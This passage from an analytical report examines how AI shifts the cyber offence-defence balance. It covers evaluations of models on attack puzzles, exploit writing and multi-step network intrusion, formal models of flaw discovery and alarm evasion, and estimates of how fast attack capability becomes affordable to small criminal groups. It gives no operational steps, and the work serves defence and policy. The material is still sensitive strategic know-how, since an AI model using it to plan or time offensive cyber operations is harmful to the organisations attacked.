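Capability also varies by task, which Sanfilippo's single level of intelligence does not allow for. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, but in a separate test of exploit writing it did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20, according to CAISI. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. An attacker with several models could therefore solve more tasks than one who used only the newest.

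### Spending on attack and on investigation

Defenders may not get the same return from extra spending as attackers. The most direct evidence is Kassianik and colleagues' July 2026 comparison of attack puzzles and defence questions. To see what larger budgets had bought, they rechecked the completed runs and counted every success that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The table shows the percentage points each model gained when they restored its full limit of $2.10.

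| Model | Gain on attack puzzles | Gain on defence questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

For Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, extra spending raised success much more on attack than on defence. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, because it had already solved most of the puzzles cheaply. Its gain on defence may also partly reflect the price of information, since one kind of lookup cost $1.29 and a single purchase took an answer over the $0.80 limit.

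Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents use the extra money. On the attack puzzles, a larger budget lets an agent explore for longer and recover from false starts. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new puzzles after more than 800 tool calls. On the defence questions, where the strongest models had nearly reached their best scores within about 20 tool calls, agents often spent the extra money on further searches after missing the key piece of evidence.

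Careful use of tools mattered more there than the amount of use. Opus 4.8 used its tools 603 times over the whole test and got the highest defence score, 93.9 per cent, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used its tools 4,938 times and scored 73.9 per cent. An analyst who ranked these two defenders by activity or token bill would have put them in the wrong order.

Memorised answers could explain part of this apparent restraint in tool use, because the questions and answers have been public for years. Opus 4.8 scored 50 per cent from the questions alone, without logs or tools, and a model that has memorised an answer has little need to search for it. Claude Fable 5 is better evidence of efficient tool use, because it scored only 14.6 per cent from the questions alone but 88.4 per cent in the full test, with just 309 tool uses.

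Kassianik and colleagues recorded only a tiny gain when they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on the defence questions, but the model did not spend more. The run with the higher limit cost $39.29 in total, compared with $43.50 for the run with the lower one. In 14 of 93 attempts, the model also reached a separate limit on the number of messages, which may have stopped it before it could spend more. The result is therefore weak evidence about what more spending on investigation would achieve.

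The difference may depend less on whether an actor is attacking or defending than on whether it can check its own work. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can test a result, for example by running a program, and may help less where feedback is missing or late. An investigator who names the wrong intruder usually gets no immediate sign of the mistake. A defender searching its own software for flaws can test each suspected flaw on a copy, as an attacker can, so its returns from spending may be closer to those on the attack puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues did not test that kind of defence.

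## What happens when both sides gain means

An attacker and a defender searching the same program for flaws can often buy the same new model in the same month. Neither gains an advantage in money or in what a dollar buys, but the outcome may still change. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models invasions and searches for software flaws, and finds that increasing both sides' investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

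### Contest success functions

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the contest success function as F(A, D), the success an attacker investing A can expect against a defender investing D. Success can be a probability, an area of territory or a number of flaws. Investment can be money, a capability such as a number of army divisions, or the welfare each side gives up to fund the conflict.

Economists often use a version named after Gordon Tullock, which Cunningham (2025), in *Offense defense balance*, works through in some admittedly loose notes on AI. A simple form is:

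attacker's chance of success = Aˣ ÷ (Aˣ + Dʸ)

The exponents *x* and *y* determine how much each side gains by investing more. If they are equal, only the ratio of investments matters, and an attacker who matches the defender has an even chance whether each invests 10 units or 1,000. If *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 1, the attacker needs D² units for an even chance against a defender who invests D units. It must therefore invest ten times as much as a defender who invests 10 units, and 100 times as much as one who invests 100.

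Cunningham also shows that each side would choose to spend a quarter of the prize's value, whatever the price of effort, if both exponents are 1 and the two sides face the same prices and value the prize equally. If an exploit is worth $100,000 to both, each spends $25,000. When tokens become cheaper, both sides buy more of them and the attacker's chance of success stays at 50 per cent. Breunig similarly argued that a defender's spending depends on the value of an exploit rather than the price of tokens.

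Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from such functions:

- **Ratio-for-success** is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can reach a stated level of success.
- **Success-from-a-ratio** is the success the attacker can expect when the two investments stand in a stated ratio.

Ratio-for-success is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, so a higher value is better for the attacker. Both measures can change as the defender's investment grows. Lynn-Jones overlooked this in 1995 when he defined the offence-defence balance as a single ratio. His definition implies that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million.

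A border wall is a simple counterexample. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker can go round it, but a wall twice as long may stop the attacker altogether. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

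### Two searches of one program

In their model of cyber attack, both sides look for flaws in the same software. The attacker wants flaws that the defender has not found, since the defender repairs the ones it finds. Suppose there are N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average:

1. The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N. This is min(N, A).
2. The defender finds min(N, D) flaws, so it misses a share of (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.
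3. The searches are independent, so on average the defender has missed the same share of the attacker's flaws as of all flaws.

Multiplying the attacker's finds by the share that the defender missed gives:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

E[S] is the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws.

| Effort on each side | Share the defender missed | Flaws only the attacker knows | Effort the attacker needs for one such flaw | That effort ÷ defender's effort |
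|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | No effort is enough | No limit |

When both sides put in little effort, they seldom find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. As their effort grows, the defender finds so many flaws that most of the attacker's finds are useless. If their efforts are equal, the attacker does best when each side has found half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

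The last column shows the offence-defence balance for an attacker who wants one unknown flaw. It falls from 0.11 to 0.04 and then rises without limit, although neither side's technology has changed relative to the other's. A large lead in effort does not prevent this. An attacker with ten times the defender's effort gets 90 unknown flaws if the defender invests 10 units, but none if the defender invests 100.

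### Conditions for the pattern

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, a conflict will follow this pattern if it meets four conditions:

- **Local defence superiority:** an attacker gains almost nothing at a point that the defender has fully covered.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point with too little cover.
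- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Their model of a ground invasion meets all four. The front has ten points, each with room for one unit of force per side, and the attacker loses two units for each defending unit it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. When each side has one unit in total, 0.8 units break through. With two or three units each, 1.2 break through, and with four the number falls back to 0.8. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop a full attacking unit.

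Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles produce two hits on average and 100 produce 20, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. A ship could avoid this only by surrounding itself with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defending drones might manage it, since they can hover and coordinate.

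### Resources multiplied by efficiency

In the flaw model, a more efficient search tool has the same effect as a larger investment:

effort = money spent ÷ cost of finding one flaw

Suppose each side has $1,000 to spend on the program with 100 flaws. If a flaw costs $100 to find, each side finds 10, and the attacker ends up with nine that the defender missed. At $20 a flaw, the attacker ends up with 25, and at $10 it ends up with none.

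An analyst who compared the two sides' budgets, or their costs, would find them equal throughout. To predict the outcome, the analyst needs to know the absolute size of each side's effort (its resources multiplied by its efficiency) and roughly how many flaws there are. An effort of 50 finds half the flaws in a program with 100, but hardly any in a program with 10,000.

If a better model brings new flaws within reach, it increases N as well as effort. It can therefore move a nearly saturated defender back to the part of the curve where growth helps attackers.

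Very few tests measure how the balance changes with the level of investment. The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* gave both sides equal means, so they provide one point on the curve relating success to the ratio of the two sides' means. Repeating them with twice the time and tokens for both sides would provide another.

### Returns to searching

The model assumes that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the one before, until none are left. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven AI models search 12 parts of Windows. The best one found 51 distinct flaws in its first million output tokens per search, at a cost of about $1,500, and 116 in all. More than half of the flaws it found came after the first million tokens, so it was still far from running out at that point.

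Effort is hard to measure from outside. Across all 84 searches, the number of flaws found was almost uncorrelated with the number of functions inspected. An analyst should therefore measure effort by expected discoveries, as the model does, rather than by activity.

Older evidence on returns is mixed. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied repairs to Mozilla, Apache and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people making repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs, which suggests each person's output was not declining. However, Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument that testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once the most obvious flaws are gone.

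Diminishing returns would stretch the curve but keep its peak. Suppose each unit of effort finds one of the 100 flaws at random, including ones the searcher already knows. Finding half of them then takes 69 units, 90 per cent takes 230 and 99 per cent takes 461. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows still rises to 25, then falls to nine and then one, but both sides have to grow much more before the defender benefits.

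An attacker may need only one remaining flaw, which is why Anderson, whom Rescorla cites, argued that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers. If each side independently finds 99 per cent of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. Both sides would have to find 99.9 per cent to reduce this to about 10 per cent. Further growth in both sides' means can therefore keep helping the defender for a long time while the software remains unsafe.

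### New flaws and slow repairs

Developers also keep adding flaws to real software. If they add ten a month, and the defender finds and repairs 90 per cent of those present each month, the number at the start of each search settles at about 11, ten of them new. Better search tools can't reduce that number below ten unless the defender searches more often or the developers write safer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can introduce flaws into widely used applications, which would increase the number added each month.

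Defenders have come closest to saturation in tests where someone planted the flaws and knew the total. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military research agency DARPA, AI found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 61 per cent. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a later system that found 36 of 40 flaws from the competition's final, while Claude Code, a general programming agent, found 26. Nobody has an equivalent count for ordinary software, so defenders who have repaired 1,000 flaws can't tell whether they are near the start or the end of the curve.

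The difference between 77 and 61 per cent matters because the model assumes that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them. If an attacker independently found 77 of 100 flaws, the defender would have missed about 18 of those but left about 30 unrepaired.

Cunningham distinguishes holes a defender can plug from holes it can only watch. Better search favours the defender when holes can be plugged, because they eventually run out. If the defender can only watch them and has limited attention, better search favours the attacker, because every hole the attacker finds is another one the defender has to watch.

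### Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

If both sides used FuzzingBrain V2 and its searches were independent, the attacker would expect to find 3.6 flaws that the defender had missed. But if the system always misses the same four flaws, both sides find the same 36, leaving the attacker with none that the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded in 2019 that correlated discoveries help defenders, and suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do.

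Before AI tools were common, there seems to have been little overlap between the vulnerabilities attackers found and those defenders found. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an estimate by the security researcher Katie Moussouris that the overlap was 9 per cent in young software and 0.8 per cent in mature products. If these are shares of the attackers' finds, and the searches were independent, they also indicate what share of all vulnerabilities defenders had found. Defenders would have been near the start of the curve, where growth on both sides helps attackers. The percentages come from a model of the market rather than a direct count.

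By 2026, researchers were often finding the same flaws in Linux. Willy Tarreau, a Linux maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that reports to the Linux security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He added that most were now correct and that the list was getting duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that the project's documentation describes several researchers finding the same flaw with AI, often on the same day.

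Duplicates can increase because the tools are alike or because few flaws are left. Even in the model with independent searches, the share of the flaws one side finds that the other side also finds rises from 10 per cent at an effort of 10 to 50 per cent at an effort of 50. But the number of correct Linux reports was rising, and it should have been falling if Linux were running out of flaws, so similar tools are the more likely explanation.

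Attackers don't report their finds to the Linux list, so duplicate reports there don't measure how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. An attacker could reduce the overlap by using a different model from the defenders. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten relatively cheap models together found most of a set of real flaws that AI had discovered before, but no single run did. Repeated runs helped, and dividing the same number of runs among different models helped more because the flaws they missed were partly different. The test specified which files contained flaws, so finding the same flaws in practice would be harder.

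### The Adversarial Discount

A repaired flaw stays repaired, but an attacker can learn to evade an alarm. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models defences that lose effectiveness as the attacker invests in AI. His formula, a version of Tullock's, is:

chance of a breach = *q*₀*h* ÷ [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*)]

Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, *d* is the defender's investment, and *s* is the breadth of the signals, such as activity logs, that its AI can use. The attacker's investment, *a*, works through two channels:

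- **Amplification** makes attacks more powerful whatever the defender does. In the formula, *h* starts at 1 and rises with *a*.
- **Erosion** makes the defender's AI less effective. In the formula, *δ* falls as *a* rises. A defender who has not invested loses nothing through this channel, since *d* is zero.

The adversarial discount is the proportion of the defender's original effectiveness that erosion has removed. Bono then compares what one more unit of investment does for each side. His "arms race ratio", R, is the increase in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attack, divided by the decrease from one more unit of defence:

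R = *h*′(1 + *δds*) ÷ (*hδs*) + |*δ*′|*d* ÷ *δ*

*h*′ and *δ*′ are the rates at which *h* and *δ* change as the attacker invests more. The first term measures amplification and the second measures erosion. A unit of defence has more effect than a unit of attack if R is below 1, and less if R is above 1. Both terms rise with *d*, so a defender who invests more makes the next unit of attack relatively more effective.

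The following example uses two invented functions, *h* = √(1 + *a*) and *δ* = 1 ÷ (1 + *a*), with *s* = 1, *q*₀ = 20 per cent and an attacker's investment of one unit.

| Defender's investment | Amplification | Erosion | R | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 15% |

The chance of a breach falls even as R rises, so a high R does not mean the attacker is winning or that defence is wasted. R also leaves out prices, because Bono measures investment by how intensively each side uses AI, not in dollars. If a unit of attack cost twice as much as a unit of defence, an R of 1.25 would be about 0.63 per dollar. An analyst would still need each side's costs to use R.

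If both sides' investments grow equally from zero, the invented functions reverse the pattern in the flaw model. The chance of a breach falls slightly, from 20 to 19 per cent at one unit each, then rises to 28 per cent at eight units and 56 per cent at 99. Slower erosion would delay the rise. In the flaw model, the defender can finish its work by repairing every flaw, but here the attacker's investment keeps reducing the value of what the defender has built. A program's flaws may therefore follow Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve while the alarms on the network around it follow Bono's. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also models capability that accumulates on both sides, and finds that an initial advantage for offence compounds.

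Bono thinks defenders could reduce the discount, but not remove it, by attacking their own systems with AI and fixing what they find. Attackers can adapt at once, whereas defenders are slow to turn their findings into safe repairs.

His main addition concerns defenders with many entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. When a fixed capacity to process signals is spread evenly over *m* entry points, the ratio before either side has invested is:

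starting R = R for one entry point × *m* ÷ [1 + *γ*(*m* − 1)]

Here *γ* measures how much signals from one entry point help to detect attacks on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose R is 0.2 with a single entry point. With ten, it rises to 2 if the defender examines each one separately, but stays at 0.2 if the signals are fully linked. A *γ* of only 0.1 reduces it from 2 to about 1.05. Two defenders with the same budget and the same AI could therefore have very different values of R if only one of them links signals across its entry points.

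Bono also argues that companies spend too much on private defences, which partly divert attackers to other companies, and too little on sharing signals, which would help everyone. He acknowledges that this argument goes beyond his formal results. He does not estimate the quantities in the ratio from data, so the ratio can't yet show which side is ahead. Bono is a principal applied researcher at Microsoft, according to its staff profile *James Bono*. Microsoft sells security products and would benefit if customers pooled more signals on large platforms.

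### The record of past technology

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the growth of computing has not changed the balance, though it should have if growth on both sides can change it this much. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, but cyber attacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. He also points out that the rate of death in war shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, despite enormous changes in weapons. He tentatively suggests that technology has little net effect because attackers also have to defend themselves. This explanation fits states better than criminal groups, which have much less to defend than the companies they attack.

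The balance can change even if the number of attacks doesn't. In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, a 2024 follow-up, Tabarrok imagines that $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The carrier's owner would pay for any effective protection that cost less than the ship. Carriers might then survive as often as before, but protecting them would cost far more. By Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, the balance moves towards offence if defenders must spend more to stop the same attack.

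Deaths in war are an even less reliable guide to the balance. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021) model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive than when its advantage is intermediate. Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, finds that the record of military technology supports the reverse of the usual view that easier attack makes war more common. War deaths can therefore stay flat even when the balance changes greatly. NDU Press (2021) describes the tactical balance as constantly shifting.

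The fall in computing costs is also a poor precedent for AI. Cheaper computers did not make flaws ten million times cheaper to find, because the search still depended on scarce experts. People also wrote far more software, which added flaws. Search effort may therefore have grown little relative to the number of flaws, in which case the model would predict little change. AI now does part of the experts' work, and Linux reports have risen more than tenfold in about two years, which suggests that search effort itself is growing fast.

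The historical record gives reason to expect that defenders will respond when attacks become cheaper, but less reason to expect that they will respond in time. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that societies usually make a technology safe by using early versions and correcting mistakes, which may be impossible if one mistake could be catastrophic. This objection is weaker for cyber attacks than for biological weapons, because the victims of most cyber attacks can recover and improve. However, a company can still suffer heavy losses while its defences catch up.

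Attack counts can't yet show whether AI has broken the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but its effect on their frequency is unknown because better detection could also explain an increase in recorded attacks.

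## How fast a capability becomes affordable to weaker actors

Attackers and defenders cannot always buy access to a new model at the same time. In April 2026, for example, an ordinary criminal group could not have bought access to Claude Mythos Preview. Those with access keep their lead until weaker actors can afford the capability or somebody publishes a model that has it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

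Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how capabilities spread when each actor trains its own AI:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is an actor's spending on training, *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations, *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, and *p* is the performance of the finished model. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Both kinds of progress reduce the cost of a given level of performance each year, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys each year, so the richest actors improve too (the performance effect).

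Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

In the following invented example, training a model with some new capability costs $1 billion at first, and the cost falls 3.5-fold a year.

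| Actor | Training budget | Time until it can train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $1 billion | Immediately |
| Medium-sized company | $50 million | 2.4 years |
| Small research group | $100,000 | 7.4 years |

By the time the company has the capability, the large investor's unchanged budget buys what $20 billion would have bought at the start. The large investor has probably moved on to something new, which the company will reach 2.4 years later again. The lag between any two actors is:

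lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Total resources therefore determine who gets a capability first, and the growth of efficiency largely determines how long the leader has it alone. The lag also grows with the leader's budget, but only logarithmically. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, doubling that budget adds less than seven months to the lag, however large the lead already is. By this formula, an American lead over China in compute of 5 to 1 would mean a lag of about 1.3 years, and a lead of 14 to 1 would mean about 2.1 years. The disagreement over how to count the chips therefore changes the estimated lag by about ten months.

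The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant and everybody benefits equally from progress. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and both changes favour the leaders. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest investors, and leading developers increasingly keep their algorithms secret. If a leader doubles its spending every two years while a follower's stays flat, the follower's lag grows by 2.2 years over eight years. But a follower does not have to train its own model if it can rent, download or steal one.

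### The price of a fixed standard of performance

Few attackers will ever train a leading model, so the cost of running one matters more to them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using price records from April 2024 to November 2025. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

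The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The estimate for software repairs was similar but much less certain, because it came from only 21 observations. Costs also fell faster at higher levels of performance. On the science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. If attacks follow the same pattern, the cost of the newest and most worrying capabilities will fall fastest.

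Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A new capability may therefore cost more at first than the last one did. If prices fall tenfold a year, a capability that first costs $3 million per success reaches a given budget about six months later than one that first costs $1 million, and one that first costs $18 million reaches it about 15 months later. Progress was also slower for actors on fixed budgets. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast.

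A group that runs open-weight models on chips it already owns benefits only from the part of the fall in price that comes from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues put that part at about threefold a year and attribute the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition among providers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the algorithmic part at 3.22-fold on the science questions, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

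### Price per token and price per task

Token prices have fallen faster. For each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that matched an older model's score. The price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

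Gundlach and colleagues think their estimates are lower partly because newer models use more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model needs five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. They also included many more models and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes the underlying estimate as covering the cost since 2023 of reaching a given level of performance with the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. The estimate therefore accounts for changes in the number of tokens a task needs, which also affect what an attacker pays.

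Zhu's own index fell much more slowly. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95 per cent confidence interval: 10 to 59 per cent). One reason for the difference is that the index covers the whole market, whereas an attacker needs only the cheapest model that can do the job. But even the lowest price per token among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025 fell only about 2.3-fold a year.

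Zhu could not determine whether the price per completed task fell, and withdrew an earlier result on this in the revised paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The estimated price per task rose or fell depending on the method, and every confidence interval for the change included zero. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level, so they do not contradict the 13-fold estimate.

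An attacker pays for completed tasks, so the estimated declines of 5- to 13-fold a year are the better guide to how fast attacks become affordable. These declines may not continue. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, although seven months is a short period to judge by because prices drop mainly when new models arrive.

### From $1 million to $10,000

The time a price takes to fall is:

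years = ln(starting price ÷ target price) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

The table applies this to a capability whose cost per success starts at $1 million and must fall to $10,000 before a small criminal group can afford it.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall | Years from $1 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token across the market | 1.7-fold | 9.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | 3.2-fold | 3.9 |
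| Gundlach and colleagues, lower estimate | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| A rate within Epoch AI's range for token prices | 50-fold | 1.2 |

The exact rate matters less when prices fall quickly. If they fall tenfold a year instead of fivefold, the wait is about ten months shorter, but shortening it by about ten more months would take a fiftyfold yearly fall. A defender who plans for a wait of two or three years would be badly wrong only if prices fell as slowly as Zhu's index suggests, and in that case would have prepared too early.

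Some actors can pay long before the price reaches $10,000. Suppose 95 groups have $200,000 each and 600 have $20,000 each. If the price falls tenfold each year, the 95 can afford a success after about eight months and the 600 after about 20 months. If it falls fivefold each year, the 95 wait about 12 months and the 600 about 29.

These calculations assume that AI accounts for the whole cost. Suppose $900,000 of the original $1 million pays for tokens and $100,000 for people and servers. If the token bill falls tenfold each year, the total drops to $109,000 after two years, but it cannot go below $100,000 unless the other costs fall too. The estimates in the table also come from general benchmarks, not from the price of cyber attacks over time, and attacks could become cheaper at a different rate.

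The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the growing use of test-time compute creates a lasting economic burden, because users pay for it every time they run a model. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Both points can be true for an attacker, because the hardest attack AI can carry out today may soon become cheap even if the hardest attack possible at any given time remains expensive.

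Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a way to track what an actor on a limited budget can do. The method estimates the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. Applied to cyber tasks, it would show how quickly poorer actors become able to afford long attacks, which neither a success rate nor a token price can show alone.

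### How far open-weight models lag behind

A weaker actor can also use an open-weight model, which its developer cannot withhold or switch off, so the actor may not have to wait for a price cut. The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight model is therefore a second measure of how long a lead lasts.

Epoch AI reported in its review of 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. This lag matters most for an individual or a small group, because larger open-weight models need hardware that few people own. Gundlach and colleagues found that on the science questions, as of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models got most of the highest scores.

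In cyber security, the lag varies widely between tasks. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network in a joint AISI and CAISI test only about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so. The true lag on this task was probably somewhat longer, because Mythos Preview existed before AISI tested it. Kimi K3 also completed the network only once, and it did much worse than the best models at exploit writing, where the lag had not ended by July.

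Even so, these lags are mostly shorter than the 1.3 to 2.1 years that the formula gives for China's disadvantage in compute. Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K3, is Chinese. The lags may be shorter partly because a country can concentrate its chips on a few models, as Harithas argued, and because later developers can copy methods that leaders have already proved. A national chip count can therefore overstate how long the leader will be the only one with a capability.

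### Gaps that close on one scale and widen on another

Whether followers are catching up also depends on how an analyst measures capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that returns to extra compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will eventually build models close to the best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which the same three researchers co-wrote, showed that this holds for some measures of capability but not for others.

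They compare a leader that spends exponentially more on training each year with a follower whose spending stays flat. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the leader's effective compute (its compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor *b* each year and the follower's by a smaller factor *a*. If *P* is performance on some measure and *C*₀ is the compute both start with, the gap after *t* years is:

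gap = *P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀)

The gap always shrinks to zero in the long run if the performance measure has an upper limit, as a success rate does. If the measure has no upper limit, under mild conditions the gap shrinks to zero only when performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Log log *C* grows extremely slowly, rising only from about 4.1 to 4.7 as compute increases from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

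The gap between two models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. In this invented example, each model has a fixed risk of making a fatal error at each step of a task, and that risk later falls to a tenth of its original level for both.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of error per step, now | 0.1% | 1% | |
| Success on a ten-step task, now | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.6 points |
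| Longest task with an even chance, now | 693 steps | 69 steps | 624 steps |
| Risk of error per step, later | 0.01% | 0.1% | |
| Success on a ten-step task, later | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task with an even chance, later | 6,931 steps | 693 steps | 6,238 steps |

The success rate is the more useful measure for the owner of a small network that an intruder can take over in ten steps. Once the follower succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the leader's extra 0.9 percentage points make almost no difference to that owner. A government worried about long operations against many connected systems would learn more from task length, where the follower has fallen further behind.

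Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to dangerous capabilities. Reproducing a known software flaw or automating a deceptive email campaign may do most of its harm once a model is good enough, so these capabilities will spread to developers with small budgets. The number of targets an actor can attack, the speed of its attacks and its ability to adapt to active defenders may have no such threshold, so large investors could keep their advantage. Restricting a rival's compute only delays its access to the capabilities that spread, but could maintain a gap in the others for as long as the restrictions last.

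The delay before weaker actors can afford a capability may be long enough to matter. Even if the gap between leaders and followers eventually closes, it usually widens first. Under one widely used estimate, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If the compute that a flat budget buys grows 3.5-fold a year, a developer on that budget would need about 3.6 years to halve the error rate. Followers could fall further behind if leaders keep more of their advances secret, although Fogelson and colleagues expect the gap to close eventually as long as some progress is shared.

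When actors compete directly, such as by racing to find the same flaw, a tiny advantage may let one of them win every time. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about algorithmic trading, where a marginally faster trader can take most of the profit. So a follower may match the leader's success rate on every benchmark and still lose the race.

Benchmarks can also rank models correctly while misstating the gaps in capability between them. Zhu found signs that six benchmarks behaved differently for newer models, possibly because the models had trained on the questions. Removing the six barely changed the ranking, but under two of Zhu's three methods it roughly halved the estimated effect of rising capability on prices. An open-weight model that ranks just behind the leader may therefore not be nearly as capable.

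### Whether defenders can use the interval

Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with the most advanced models could use their lead for defence, such as by finding flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Even if the weaker models catch up in quality, these developers could run more copies of their own. This defence would work less well where attack has an inherent advantage. For example, an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

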